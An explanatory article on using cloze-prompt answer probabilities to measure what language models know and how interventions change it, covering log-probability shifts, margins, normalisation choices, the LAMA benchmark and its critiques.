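# Cloze Probability as a Measure of What a Language Model Knows

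## How a fill-in-the-blank prompt becomes a confidence score

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. After "The capital of Australia is", it gives some probability to "Canberra", some to "Sydney", and smaller amounts to many other continuations. Researchers who study what such models know often treat the probability of the correct answer as the model's confidence in the fact. To measure the effect of an intervention, such as further training, an edit to one stored fact, or a change to the training data, they record this probability before and after. They take a rise as a sign that the model gained knowledge and a fall as a sign that it lost some.

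This procedure uses a cloze prompt, which is a sentence or question with the answer left out for the model to complete. The word "cloze" comes from a 1953 readability test by Wilson Taylor, who deleted words from a passage mechanically. According to Matuschak's notes on Taylor's paper, Taylor contrasted this with exams that blank out chosen points of information. Language-model researchers now do something closer to those exams. They usually start from a database of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth, Florence. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method, describes how researchers write one template per relation ("[X] was born in") and fill in the subjects, so that a single template yields as many prompts as the database has people.

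Psychologists of language use "cloze probability" in an older sense, to mean the share of people who fill in a blank with a given word. A language model's probability for a word is a poor estimate of that share. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), language models gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three in four people supplied.

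### From tokens to an answer probability

Language models work on tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. A longer word may take two tokens, say "Can" and "berra", and then no single number in the model's output is the probability of "Canberra". The researcher has to build it from the parts with the chain rule of probability. Write $x$ for the prompt and $a = a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$ for the tokens of the correct answer. The answer probability is

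$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}).$$

Suppose a model gives "Can" a probability of 0.40 after "The capital of Australia is", and gives "berra" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of Australia is Can". The answer probability of "Canberra" is then 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36.

Products of many small numbers become unmanageably small, so researchers take natural logarithms and add:

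$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}).$$

This sum is the log-probability of the answer. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) use it to score every answer option in their comparison of testing methods, *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* The log-probability is zero when the model is certain of the answer and negative otherwise, so a value closer to zero means more confidence. For "Canberra" it is log 0.36 = −1.02. Some papers reverse the sign and call the result surprisal.

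The 0.90 can be computed even if the model would never have written "Can", because the researcher supplies that token. The researcher feeds the prompt and the correct answer into the model as one string, and the model computes a distribution over next tokens at every position. The researcher then reads off the probability of "Can" at the last token of the prompt, and the probability of "berra" at "Can". Scoring an answer this way, by feeding the model the correct earlier tokens instead of letting it write them, is called teacher forcing. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026), whose *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* documents software for measuring what small models absorb from made-up arithmetic, point out that one pass through the model gives an exact log-probability for any candidate answer, including answers the model would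 not have generated. The drawback is that every token after the first is scored in a context the model may never reach unaided, which can inflate its scores on long answers.

Some older models, such as BERT, fill in a blank using the words on both sides, so the left-to-right chain rule does not apply to them. For these models, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, hide each token of the sentence in turn, take the log-probability of the hidden token given the rest, and add up the results. The sum is good enough for ranking candidate answers, but it is not the log-probability of the sentence.

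### The probability shift and the margin

Let the intervention now happen. The probability shift is the log-probability of the correct answer afterwards minus its value before:

$$\Delta(a) = \log P_{\text{after}}(a \mid x) - \log P_{\text{before}}(a \mid x) = \log \frac{P_{\text{after}}(a \mid x)}{P_{\text{before}}(a \mid x)}.$$

The shift is the logarithm of a ratio, as the right-hand side shows. A shift of −0.69 means that the probability halved, and −2.30 means that it fell to a tenth. In the invented example, suppose the probability of "Can" drops from 0.40 to 0.10 while that of "berra" stays at 0.90. The answer probability falls from 0.36 to 0.09 and the log-probability from −1.02 to −2.41. The shift is −1.39, which means that the answer probability fell to a quarter.

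Because the shift is a ratio, it is hard to interpret without the starting probability. A fall from 0.000004 to 0.000001 is also a shift of −1.39, but a model that started with so low a probability showed hardly any sign of knowing the fact it supposedly lost.

The shift also leaves out what happened to the other answers. The margin brings one of them back in. It is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a named wrong answer $b$:

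$$m(a, b) = \log P(a \mid x) - \log P(b \mid x).$$

A positive margin means the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. If "Sydney", a single token here, starts at 0.30, the margin is log(0.36/0.30) = 0.18. Two things could then happen to the probability of "Sydney" while that of "Canberra" falls by a factor of four.

| | Before | After, if "Sydney" falls | After, if "Sydney" rises |
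|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Canberra" | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Probability shift of "Canberra" | – | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Probability of "Sydney" | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.60 |
| Margin of "Canberra" over "Sydney" | +0.18 | +0.18 | −1.90 |

If "Sydney" falls to 0.075, both cities have lost three quarters of their probability and the margin has not changed. The lost probability went to other openings, perhaps because the model now tends to continue with "a planned city in the south-east" or "located inland" instead of naming a city straight after "is". If "Sydney" rises to 0.60, it has gained exactly the 0.30 that "Can" lost, and the margin reverses. We would expect this pattern when an intervention has replaced a true belief with a false one. If a paper reported only the shift of −1.39, readers could not tell whether the model's phrasing or its belief about the capital had changed.

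The margin is also incomplete, since it covers only the rival the researcher named. With "Sydney" at 0.075, "Melbourne" could be at 0.50 and the margin would not show it. Kissling and colleagues avoid this by converting the scores of all the candidate answers into probabilities and subtracting the second-largest from the largest, whichever answers those are. But their margin can never be negative. It measures how far the model's top answer is ahead of the next one, and it can be as large for a wrong answer as for a right one.

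Subtracting one probability from another helps because the probability of a string depends on many things besides the property under study, and a well-chosen comparison removes some of them. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue this for grammar in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, using 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are unrelated, because it also depends on what they are about. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same meaning avoids this problem. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to facts in *Truth in Contrast*. They score the same claim twice, once after a text that introduces a factual statement and once after a text that introduces a non-factual one, and subtract. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, either score alone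 separated true claims from false ones at 0.60 to 0.63, while the difference reached 0.69, which is better but still far from a clean measure of truth.

The probability shift is also a subtraction of this kind. "Sydney" is a more common word than "Canberra", which presumably raises its probability in any model, but whatever the intervention leaves unchanged is present both before and after, so it cancels. The change in the margin equals the shift of the correct answer minus the shift of the wrong one, so anything that lowers the probabilities of all city names by the same factor cancels too. If the shift for "Canberra" is −1.39 and "Sydney" falls by the same factor, the change in the margin is −1.39 − (−1.39) = 0. If "Sydney" rises instead, with a shift of 0.69, the change is −1.39 − 0.69 = −2.08.

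### Choices that change the number

Every further token multiplies the answer probability by a number below 1, so long answers tend to score worse than short ones. A model that ranks options by raw log-probability may often pick the shortest, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains. The usual remedy is the length-normalised log-probability,

$$\bar{\ell}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{n} \log P(a \mid x),$$

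where $n$ is the length of the answer in tokens. Turned back into a probability, it is the geometric mean of the token probabilities: 0.60 for "Canberra" before the intervention and 0.30 after it.

Researchers disagree about whether averaging over tokens is the right way to correct for length. EleutherAI, the research group behind a widely used testing program, prefers to divide by the number of bytes, as it explains in its blog post *multiple choice normalization*. Two models can give a string the same probability but different per-token scores because they split it into different tokens. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers. Marques and colleagues used a per-token mean in the first version of their toolkit but dropped it as the main score in the second, because the mean is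 not the probability of any event. A mean of 60% for "Canberra", for example, does not imply that the model would produce that answer 60% of the time.

Much of this dispute concerns ranking different answers, and it matters less for a probability shift, which compares one answer with itself. The length $n$ is the same on both sides, so normalising divides the shift by $n$ without changing its direction. For "Canberra", it turns −1.39 into −0.69, which makes a fourfold fall in probability look like a twofold one. This difference in size can mislead anyone who compares papers that used different conventions, and averaging raw scores over many facts gives long answers more weight.

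Margins are more easily distorted. "Canberra" has two tokens and "Sydney" has one, so normalising by token count halves Canberra's log-probability and leaves Sydney's unchanged. If both cities' probabilities fall fourfold, the raw log-probability margin stays at 0.18, but the normalised margin doubles from 0.69 to 1.39. The model would seem to have become more confident in Canberra, but only because of the normalisation.

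Another way to normalise is to subtract the answer's log-probability without the question, which gives $\log P(a \mid x) - \log P(a)$. This corrects for answers that are likely regardless of the prompt. Qian and colleagues caution that the result can exceed 1 when exponentiated, so it is not a probability either.

Researchers must also decide which tokens to count. Scoring only the first token takes little compute and is often harmless. In the Canberra example, it gives 0.40 instead of 0.36, and the shift is −1.39 either way because only the first token's probability changed. But "Can" also begins "Canada" and "Canton". If an intervention left "Can" at 0.40 and cut "berra" from 0.90 to 0.10, the first-token score would not change, but the probability of the whole answer would fall from 0.36 to 0.04.

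A similar problem arises at the end of the answer. In Marques and colleagues' arithmetic tests, "2" can be the beginning of "20", so the probability of "2" includes cases where the model goes on to write "20". They therefore end every answer with a line break and count it as the last token. This makes the candidates mutually exclusive, and the score becomes the probability that the model writes this answer and stops. The method works well for numbers, but in ordinary prose the probability of the end marker can change for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. Suppose a full stop after "Canberra" had a probability of 0.50 before the intervention and 0.25 after it, because the model had become wordier. Counting the full stop would take the shift from −1.39 to −2.08 with no further change in what the model knows about Australia.

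Kissling and colleagues score the entire sentence, including the prompt. They compared this with scoring only the answer tokens, and compared summing with averaging. Summing over the whole sentence gave the best combination of accuracy and calibration (how well confidence matches the rate of correct answers). This makes sense for choosing among candidate answers, but it is riskier for comparing one model before and after an intervention, because the score drops if the words "The capital of Australia is" become less likely, even if the model completes them exactly as before.

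A last group of choices concerns the alternatives. Many tests use a fixed list of answers and report the share of probability that the correct one has within the list:

$$P(a \mid x, \text{list}) = \frac{P(a \mid x)}{\sum_{b \in \text{list}} P(b \mid x)}.$$

If the list contains only the two cities, "Canberra" has a share of 0.55 before the intervention, 0.55 if "Sydney" falls too, and 0.13 if "Sydney" rises. Here the share carries the same information as the margin. The share also depends on the other candidates on the list, which is why Marques and colleagues score every model against the same 35 candidate numbers. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the model picks one. The scored answer is then a letter such as "B", and its probability depends partly on whether the model can handle lettered lists.

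These details can decide a study's outcome. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models, each trained on a different collection of text, under two defensible set-ups. One used cloze prompts, raw log-probabilities and accuracy, while the other used multiple-choice prompts, scores normalised by the number of characters, and answer probability. They also averaged over tasks differently. The two rankings were largely opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.6, and the collection that came first in one came last in the other. A shift in score is therefore meaningful only if the prompt, answer, scored tokens and normalisation are identical before and after. Marques and colleagues ensure this by running the same measuring function on every model.

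### Probability, production and knowledge

"The model gives this answer a high probability", "the model gives this answer" and "the model knows this" are separate claims, but it is easy to mistake each one for the next.

Answer probability measures how likely a model is to produce one string after one prompt. If the model writes by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, an answer probability of 0.36 means that it continues with "Canberra" in about 36 of 100 attempts. Many systems instead take the most probable token at each step, so a token's probability matters only through its rank. When both cities fell, "Can" ended at 0.10. If the remaining probability is spread over many openings, none of them above 0.10, the model still writes "Canberra" every time, despite the fourfold fall. A shift too small to notice can also reverse the order of two answers at 0.31 and 0.30.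 Researchers who want to see gradual change therefore prefer probability to a count of right answers.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *LUMOS* that accuracy and length-normalised answer probability can move in opposite directions. They studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. On multiple-choice questions drawn from academic documents in that text, accuracy rose from 75.5% for the model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to 79.8% for the one with 13 billion, while the probability fell from 63.2% to 29.7%. For the 32-billion model, accuracy rose to 83.0% and the probability to 57.1%. Ranking the models by probability would put the middle one far below the smallest, although it answered more questions correctly. When the smallest model reasoned in writing before answering questions about events after its training, its normalised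 probability rose from 28.2% to 52.8%, but its accuracy fell from 33.9% to 31.7%.

Knowing a fact involves more than filling in a blank. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can also name the country when given the city, recognise the claim in other words, and use it to work out where the parliament sits. A single prompt tests none of these abilities. A low probability does not establish that a model lacks the fact, because the wording of a prompt can change the probability a great deal. In *How to Query Language Models?*, Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) raised BERT's probability for "village" as the completion of "Rodmarton is a" from 14.7% to 75.5% by changing only the example sentence in front of it. A high probability does not establish knowledge either, because models can also reach the right word through bias in the prompt, through words that often appear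 together, or by guessing, as *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

### The argument for reading knowledge from probability

If probability and knowledge are different things, why use one to measure the other? The reasoning is often implicit. Adolphs and colleagues compress it into one step: models learn to predict the most probable word, and "hence" one tests their factual knowledge by hiding the object of a fact. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) proposes that a lower surprisal for "Paris" than for "London" or "Berlin" after "The capital of France is" would indicate that the model has encoded the association. Written out in full for the case of an intervention, the argument runs:

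1. Training adjusted the model's parameters so as to raise the log-probability of the text in its training data.
2. That text states facts, often many times over, so a model that predicts it well gives high probability to the right names in the right places.
3. The cloze prompt does not contain the answer, so whatever favours the answer comes from the parameters.
4. The intervention changed the parameters, while the prompt, the answer and the scoring stayed the same.
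5. So a change in the answer's probability reflects a change in what the parameters store about the fact.

The strongest part of the argument is its first premise, that the cloze score measures a model on the task it was built for. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, minimises $-\sum_t \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$ over the tokens $w_t$ of the training text. The cloze score is the same sum without the minus sign, taken over only the tokens of one answer. This is one reason to think that probabilities may be more reliable than a model's replies to questions, as *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) suggests for knowledge of language. The premise holds less well after post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because that phase can reward helpful replies instead of likely text.

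The second premise is true with a qualification. Training text also contains errors, jokes and fiction, and many sentences in which "Sydney" appears soon after "Australia". The model learns to reproduce how people write, so its probabilities match the truth only to the extent that the text does.

The last step is the weak one because premises 1 to 4 establish that the parameters changed in some way that bears on this continuation, but not that the change concerned the fact. The Canberra example would satisfy all four premises even if the probability of "Sydney" fell too and the model had merely stopped naming a city straight after "is". The conclusion requires a further premise that nothing else in the parameters, such as habits of phrasing, the general frequency of a word or the expected length of a reply, changed enough to change the probability. Experiments can test that premise. If the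 probability of "Ottawa" after "The capital of Canada is" also falls fourfold, and the intervention had nothing to do with Canada, then the fall for "Canberra" is no evidence that the model lost a fact about Australia.

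## The LAMA test and what else can raise an answer's probability

Cloze prompts became the standard test of a language model's factual knowledge with LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a collection of about 51,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, where they say a model knows a fact if it can fill in the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact. Youssef and colleagues surveyed papers that cite this one and by 2023 had found 44 datasets for probing factual knowledge.

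The 2019 scores are out of date, since the best model in the comparison, BERT-large, had 340 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as large models have had since. But the arguments about what those scores meant apply to any cloze scores, including scores taken before and after an intervention.

### How LAMA works

Most of LAMA's facts come from T-REx, a collection that links facts in the database Wikidata to Wikipedia text. Petroni and colleagues took up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations and wrote one template per relation. Google-RE, another collection, supplied birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. For common-sense knowledge, they took sentences that the ConceptNet database was built from and masked one word, as in "Ravens can ___". They also rewrote 305 questions from the reading test SQuAD, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of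 relativity was developed by ___".

Every answer had to be a single token. Longer answers would have required extra settings, such as length normalisation, and Petroni and colleagues feared that these would obscure the knowledge they were trying to measure. ELMo's vocabulary had some 800,000 tokens and BERT's had 30,000, and it is harder to rank the right word first in a longer list, so each model ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all of them shared. The main score, precision at one, is the percentage of facts for which the correct token ranked first, averaged over relations. If a subject had several correct answers, such as a country with several neighbours, the test removed all but the one being tested before ranking.

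The table gives this score for the six models. Fairseq-fconv and Transformer-XL use only the words before the blank, while ELMo and BERT use the words on both sides. The baseline ignores the subject and always ranks the relation's most frequent answer first.

| Model | Google-RE | T-REx | ConceptNet | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.4 | 22.0 | 4.8 | – |
| Fairseq-fconv | 2.6 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
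| Transformer-XL | 1.6 | 18.3 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| ELMo | 2.0 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo 5.5B | 3.0 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| BERT-base | 9.8 | 31.1 | 15.6 | 14.1 |
| BERT-large | 10.5 | 32.3 | 19.2 | 17.4 |
| Number of facts | 5,527 | 34,039 | 11,458 | 305 |

BERT-large scored highest of the language models on every source and did about as well as a conventional system for extracting facts from text. That system received the sentences that state the facts, plus generous help in matching names, and scored 33.8 on T-REx and 7.6 on Google-RE. But always giving the most common answer scored 22.0 on T-REx, higher than every model except the two BERTs. BERT-large's average on T-REx also varied widely by type of relation, from 74.5 for one-to-one relations such as capitals to 24.3 for many-to-many relations, in which each subject can have several objects and vice versa.

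Precision at one ignores much of the information in the probabilities. After "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", BERT-large gave Rome and Florence the same log-probability to one decimal place, −1.8. The correct answer, Florence, ranked just below Rome, so the prediction counted as wrong. Across all of T-REx, the correct token was among BERT's top ten about 60% of the time. Petroni and colleagues also found that BERT-large was right more often when it gave its first choice a higher log-probability, which gives some support for reading probability as confidence.

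### The lower-bound claim

Petroni and colleagues described the score as a lower bound on what a model knows. They wrote the templates by hand, and for some relations a different wording retrieved more facts, so a wrong answer might be due to the template's wording. They compared this to a conventional database, which returns nothing if a user queries "is-working-for" when the relation is named "works-for".

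The claim needs a further assumption. Let $K$ be the set of facts that the model stores, and $R_t$ the set of facts that it completes correctly under template $t$. The score measures the size of $R_t$, and this is sure to be a lower bound on the size of $K$ if

$$R_t \subseteq K.$$

A clumsy template only removes facts from $R_t$, which does not weaken the claim. But when the model correctly completes a fact it does not store, $R_t$ gains a fact from outside $K$, and enough of these can raise the score above what the model knows. Petroni and colleagues themselves raised this problem, warning that BERT-large might have learned only which names tend to occur together. Much of the later criticism amounts to estimating how much of $R_t$ lies outside $K$.

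### Guessing from names and templates

BERT-base completes "The native language of Jean Marais is" with "French", which is correct. For Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor but with an Italian-sounding name, it produces "Italian". Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, suspected that BERT got many LAMA questions right from the spelling of names, and used two filters to delete the questions that names made easy. One removed every fact whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as Apple Watch and its maker, Apple. This removed 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. The other filter, for facts about people, prompted BERT with a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language:" for each part of a person's name, and deleted the fact if the correct answer was among the top three completions. This removed 58% of the facts about native languages.

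On T-REx and Google-RE together, BERT-base fell from 29.2 to 22.3 after the name-match filter and to 20.2 after both filters. BERT-large fell from 30.6 to 23.0. BERT may have known some of the deleted facts, or they may have been easier for other reasons, so the drop alone does not prove that it was guessing from names. But Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that receives a vector computed from Wikipedia's text and links in place of the name, so it could not use the spelling. Its score fell only from 29.1 to 28.2. The remaining questions were therefore not much harder, and most of BERT-base's nine-point drop probably comes from the names.

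A template can favour certain answers even without a subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, hid both the subject and the object, leaving BERT-large with only the template, such as "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the model's distribution of answers correlated above 0.6 with the one it produced when it saw the subjects.

A second test, WIKI-UNI, uses the same 41 relations as LAMA, but every answer to a relation is equally frequent. The five most common answers cover 48% of a relation's facts on average in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT's predictions hardly changed, with its five most frequent answers making up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI. Its precision fell from 30.4 to 16.5. The fall in precision is weaker evidence that BERT favours certain answers regardless of the facts, because WIKI-UNI contains more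 rare places and names, about which BERT may have learned less. The unchanged predictions are stronger evidence, because BERT kept producing the same few answers even though the facts were different.

Cao and colleagues found something similar when they put an example in front of the prompt, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii". These examples mostly helped BERT produce the right type of answer, say a city instead of a year. Among answers of that type, the rank of the correct one rose or fell at random. This may also explain the large effect that Adolphs and colleagues obtained for "village" by changing only the example sentence.

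### Negation, distraction and paraphrase

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into LAMA's prompts. BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of 0.61 (log-probability −0.5) after "Birds can" and 0.74 (−0.3) after "Birds cannot", so it gave the false completion the higher probability. Across the 23 T-REx relations in which many subjects can share one answer, BERT-large's first choice stayed the same after negation in 45% of cases, and ELMo 5.5B's did in 89%.

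Predicting "Moscow" after "was not born in" can be reasonable for a model trained to continue sentences as people would, since someone who writes "was not born in Moscow" is probably writing about a person with some connection to Moscow. BERT also handled a few negations sensibly. After "The capital of X is not", it switched from cities to words like "listed" and "known". Its architecture can also handle negation. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT from scratch on invented sentences, half of them negated. It memorised the ones it saw but completed only 20% of new ones correctly. After further training to classify sentences as true or false, it classified all the new ones correctly. So BERT could learn negation from labelled examples but did not learn it from predicting words. A high probability for "fly" after "Birds can" is good evidence that BERT associates birds with flying, but much weaker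 evidence that it represents the claim that birds can fly.

Their other experiment is more relevant to probability shifts. They put a single wrong word and a question mark before the prompt. With "Kiev?" in front of "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of", the log-probability of "Moscow" dropped from −1.2 to −6.1, a fall in probability from 0.30 to 0.002, although the model's parameters had not changed. Across the same 23 relations, they tested the facts that BERT-large had got right. BERT got 60% of these wrong after a wrong word to which it already gave a high probability, and 22% wrong after a random word. With twenty neutral sentences between the likely wrong word and the prompt, BERT still got 41% wrong.

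Ordinary rewording can change the answer too. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) collected 328 templates for 38 relations and compared a model's first choices across every pair of templates for the same fact. BERT-large gave the same answer for only 61.1% of pairs, even though they made the task easier by allowing only answers that occur in the relation. For Adriaan Pauw, it correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, but it completed "native to" with Madagascar and chose Luxembourg for the blank in "___-born person".

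These results complicate the lower-bound claim. BERT-large got 48.1% of facts right with LAMA's own template, 65.7% with at least one template and 29.5% with all of them. The LAMA score is therefore too low if one success is enough to establish knowledge, but too high if knowing a fact means getting it right however the question is phrased. The 65.7% must include some lucky guesses, because a relation has between eight and nine templates on average, and each gives the model another chance to guess the right answer from a short list.

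Elazar and colleagues reduced the inconsistency, but did not remove it, by training BERT-base further with a penalty for giving different probabilities to the same answers under two paraphrases. They trained it on three relations, and its consistency on 25 others rose from 58.2% to 64.0%. Accuracy on those 25 relations also rose, from 45.6% to 47.4%, although the training had supplied no facts about them. Someone who didn't know how the training worked could have mistaken this small gain for new knowledge.

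### Prompts that learn facts

If a handwritten template gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, a better prompt should give a tighter one. Researchers therefore searched for prompts automatically, using other facts of the same relation as training data. LPAQA mined and paraphrased sentences, raising BERT-base's T-REx score from 31.1% to 34.1%. AutoPrompt searched for arbitrary strings of tokens and reached 42.2%. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. Its method, OptiPrompt, places a few adjustable vectors around the blank and leaves BERT itself unchanged. It tunes the vectors to raise the log-probability of the correct answers for 800 training facts per relation, and it reached 48.6%.

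Either BERT stored more facts than earlier prompts had retrieved, or some of the correct answers came from training the prompts. Training could help even though the training facts did not overlap with the test facts, because answers within a relation follow patterns. In the training data, 60% of native languages are French and 72% of continents are Antarctica. Zhong and colleagues fitted a naive Bayes classifier, a simple word-counting method with no language model, to the same training facts. It got 24.6% of the T-REx facts right. Its score on manufacturers was 62%, because it learned, for instance, that BMW makes things with "BMW" in their names.

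As a more direct control, they replaced BERT with a network of the same design whose parameters were all random, so it stored no facts, and tuned prompts for it. AutoPrompt got no facts right, but OptiPrompt still got some, mostly with prompts that made the network give the relation's most common answer every time. When they randomised only the vectors that represent the input tokens, both methods got some facts right. Prompts for the real BERT can work the same way. AutoPrompt's prompt for the relation "position held", which contains "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", produced "bishop" for every person in the test.

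Finally, they called a fact easy if naive Bayes or a randomised BERT could predict it after training on the same data, and hard otherwise.

| Facts | Handwritten | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt's lead of 11.1 points over the handwritten prompts shrinks to 2.4 on the hard facts, so most of that lead probably came from the training data. OptiPrompt is 6.3 points ahead of AutoPrompt even on the hard facts, which suggests it also retrieves more of what BERT stores. Zhong and colleagues draw this conclusion cautiously, because a better method might also predict some of the hard facts from the training data.

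Cao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about mined prompts. When the fact being tested was where a person worked, the prompt "was born in" scored 40.3 and "used to work in" only 11.0. The first prompt is about birthplace, but even without a subject it produces a distribution of answers close to the one in LAMA.

The score of an optimised prompt is not a lower bound on what the model knows, because some of the knowledge may be in the prompt. A before-and-after comparison should at least use the same prompt both times, since a prompt retuned after the intervention could supply facts that the model had lost.

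### Synonyms compete for probability

The probabilities at a blank add up to 1, so each acceptable wording leaves less probability for the others. After "Pope Clement VII has the position of", BERT-large ranked "cardinal" first with a natural log probability of −2.4, followed by "Pope" at −2.5 and "pope" at −2.6. LAMA's expected answer was "pope", so the prediction counted as an error, even though the two spellings of "pope" have a combined probability of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for "cardinal".

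Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, gave the problem its name. In one of their examples, a man wants to submerge himself in water, and the correct option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not on the list. Their correction refines the normalisation that divides by the answer's probability without the question. In logarithms:

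$$\text{score}(a) = \log P(a \mid x) - \log P(a \mid x_{\text{domain}}).$$

Here $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short string, such as "the answer is:", that sets up the kind of answer but leaves out the question. Holtzman and colleagues introduced it because GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave erratic probabilities to answers with no context. A rare phrase has a low probability in both terms, so much of the penalty for rarity cancels.

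With this correction, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. On ARC Easy, another set of science questions, it fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases. If so, the correction would remove a useful clue.

To test whether competition between wordings was the cause, they reversed some questions. The original format compared the probabilities of "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because", while the reversed format compared the probability of "the bar closed" after each reason. The scored string is then the same for every option, so no wording competes with another. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original format but left it at about −12 in the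 reversed one. The overall results are less convincing. Raw probability was more accurate on the reversed questions for only four of the eight models, and for the largest it was slightly less accurate, at 83.6% against 85.2%.

The correction also does not add together the probabilities of synonyms. BERT-large gave "Labour" a probability of 0.27 and "Labor" 0.06 as the party of Gordon Scholes, an Australian politician whose party uses the spelling "Labor". If further training on Australian newspapers swapped the two figures, the log-probability of the expected answer, "Labor", would rise by 1.6, although the model had learned nothing about Scholes. Dividing by the answer's probability without the question would remove only the part of this rise that came from "Labor" becoming more likely everywhere. Adding the probabilities of both spellings would remove all of it, but that requires a complete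 list of acceptable answers.

### Ranking statements and dropping templates

In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) replaced the blank with a choice between complete statements. For each of 7,731 facts, they generated alternative sentences, one of them correct, and counted the model as right if it gave the correct sentence the highest log-likelihood. This removes LAMA's restriction to single-token answers and works for both left-to-right models and models like BERT. They tested 22 models, including both kinds. They also designed the questions to avoid the uneven answer frequencies that had rewarded guessing. In *LM-Pub-Quiz*, Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2024) turned BEAR into software that works with a common training library, so that researchers can monitor what knowledge a model gains or loses as training continues. Kissling and colleagues were still comparing ways to score whole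 sentences in 2026. Ranking statements prevents stray words such as "listed" from competing with the answers, but the score still depends on the template, and a name like Ceccaldi is as misleading in a complete sentence as it is before a blank.

Youssef and colleagues describe another remedy, for cases where an answer is probable merely because words occur together. Researchers compare the probability of the correct object under the right relation with its probability under a wrong one. For example, Dante was born in Florence and died in Ravenna. If a model gives "Florence" the same probability after "Dante died in" as after "Dante was born in", its score on the birthplace reflects little more than an association between the two names.

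Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, masked the answer in naturally occurring text instead of templates. On T-REx, BERT-large scored 72% with natural text and 30% with templates. The ranking of the models also changed, with RoBERTa-large seventh of 16 on natural text and twelfth on templates. Natural sentences often contain further clues, and Cao and colleagues had found that extra context helps mainly when it contains the answer or allows BERT to reconstruct it. These sentences also came from Wikipedia, which was in BERT's training data, so BERT may have seen them before. The 72% is therefore not necessarily a better lower bound on what BERT knows.

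*MALAMUTE* (Shaier, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied the template-free approach to much larger models, with 116,887 prompts from 71 university textbooks in English, Spanish and Polish. On the English prompts, Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, supplied the missing term 57.5% of the time when given a sentence and 67.0% when given a whole paragraph. GPT-4o reached 53.4% and 63.5%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have long overtaken them. For models of this kind, the researchers also replaced answer probability with a check for whether the expected term appeared anywhere in the reply. This method allows for wordy replies but cannot detect a change in confidence.

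### Which biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison

Many of these objections are weaker when researchers compare the same model before and after an intervention, because any bias the intervention doesn't affect cancels out of the change in probability.

Even a stable bias can distort the comparison, though, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose a model, based on the name alone, gives "French" a probability of 0.80 for Jean Marais and 0.05 for Daniel Ceccaldi, and then learns that both men are native French speakers. The log-probability can rise by at most 0.22 for Marais, but by up to 3.00 for Ceccaldi. An average over many facts will therefore understate learning for facts the model could already guess. A count of right answers would miss the change for Marais, since "French" was already the model's top answer.

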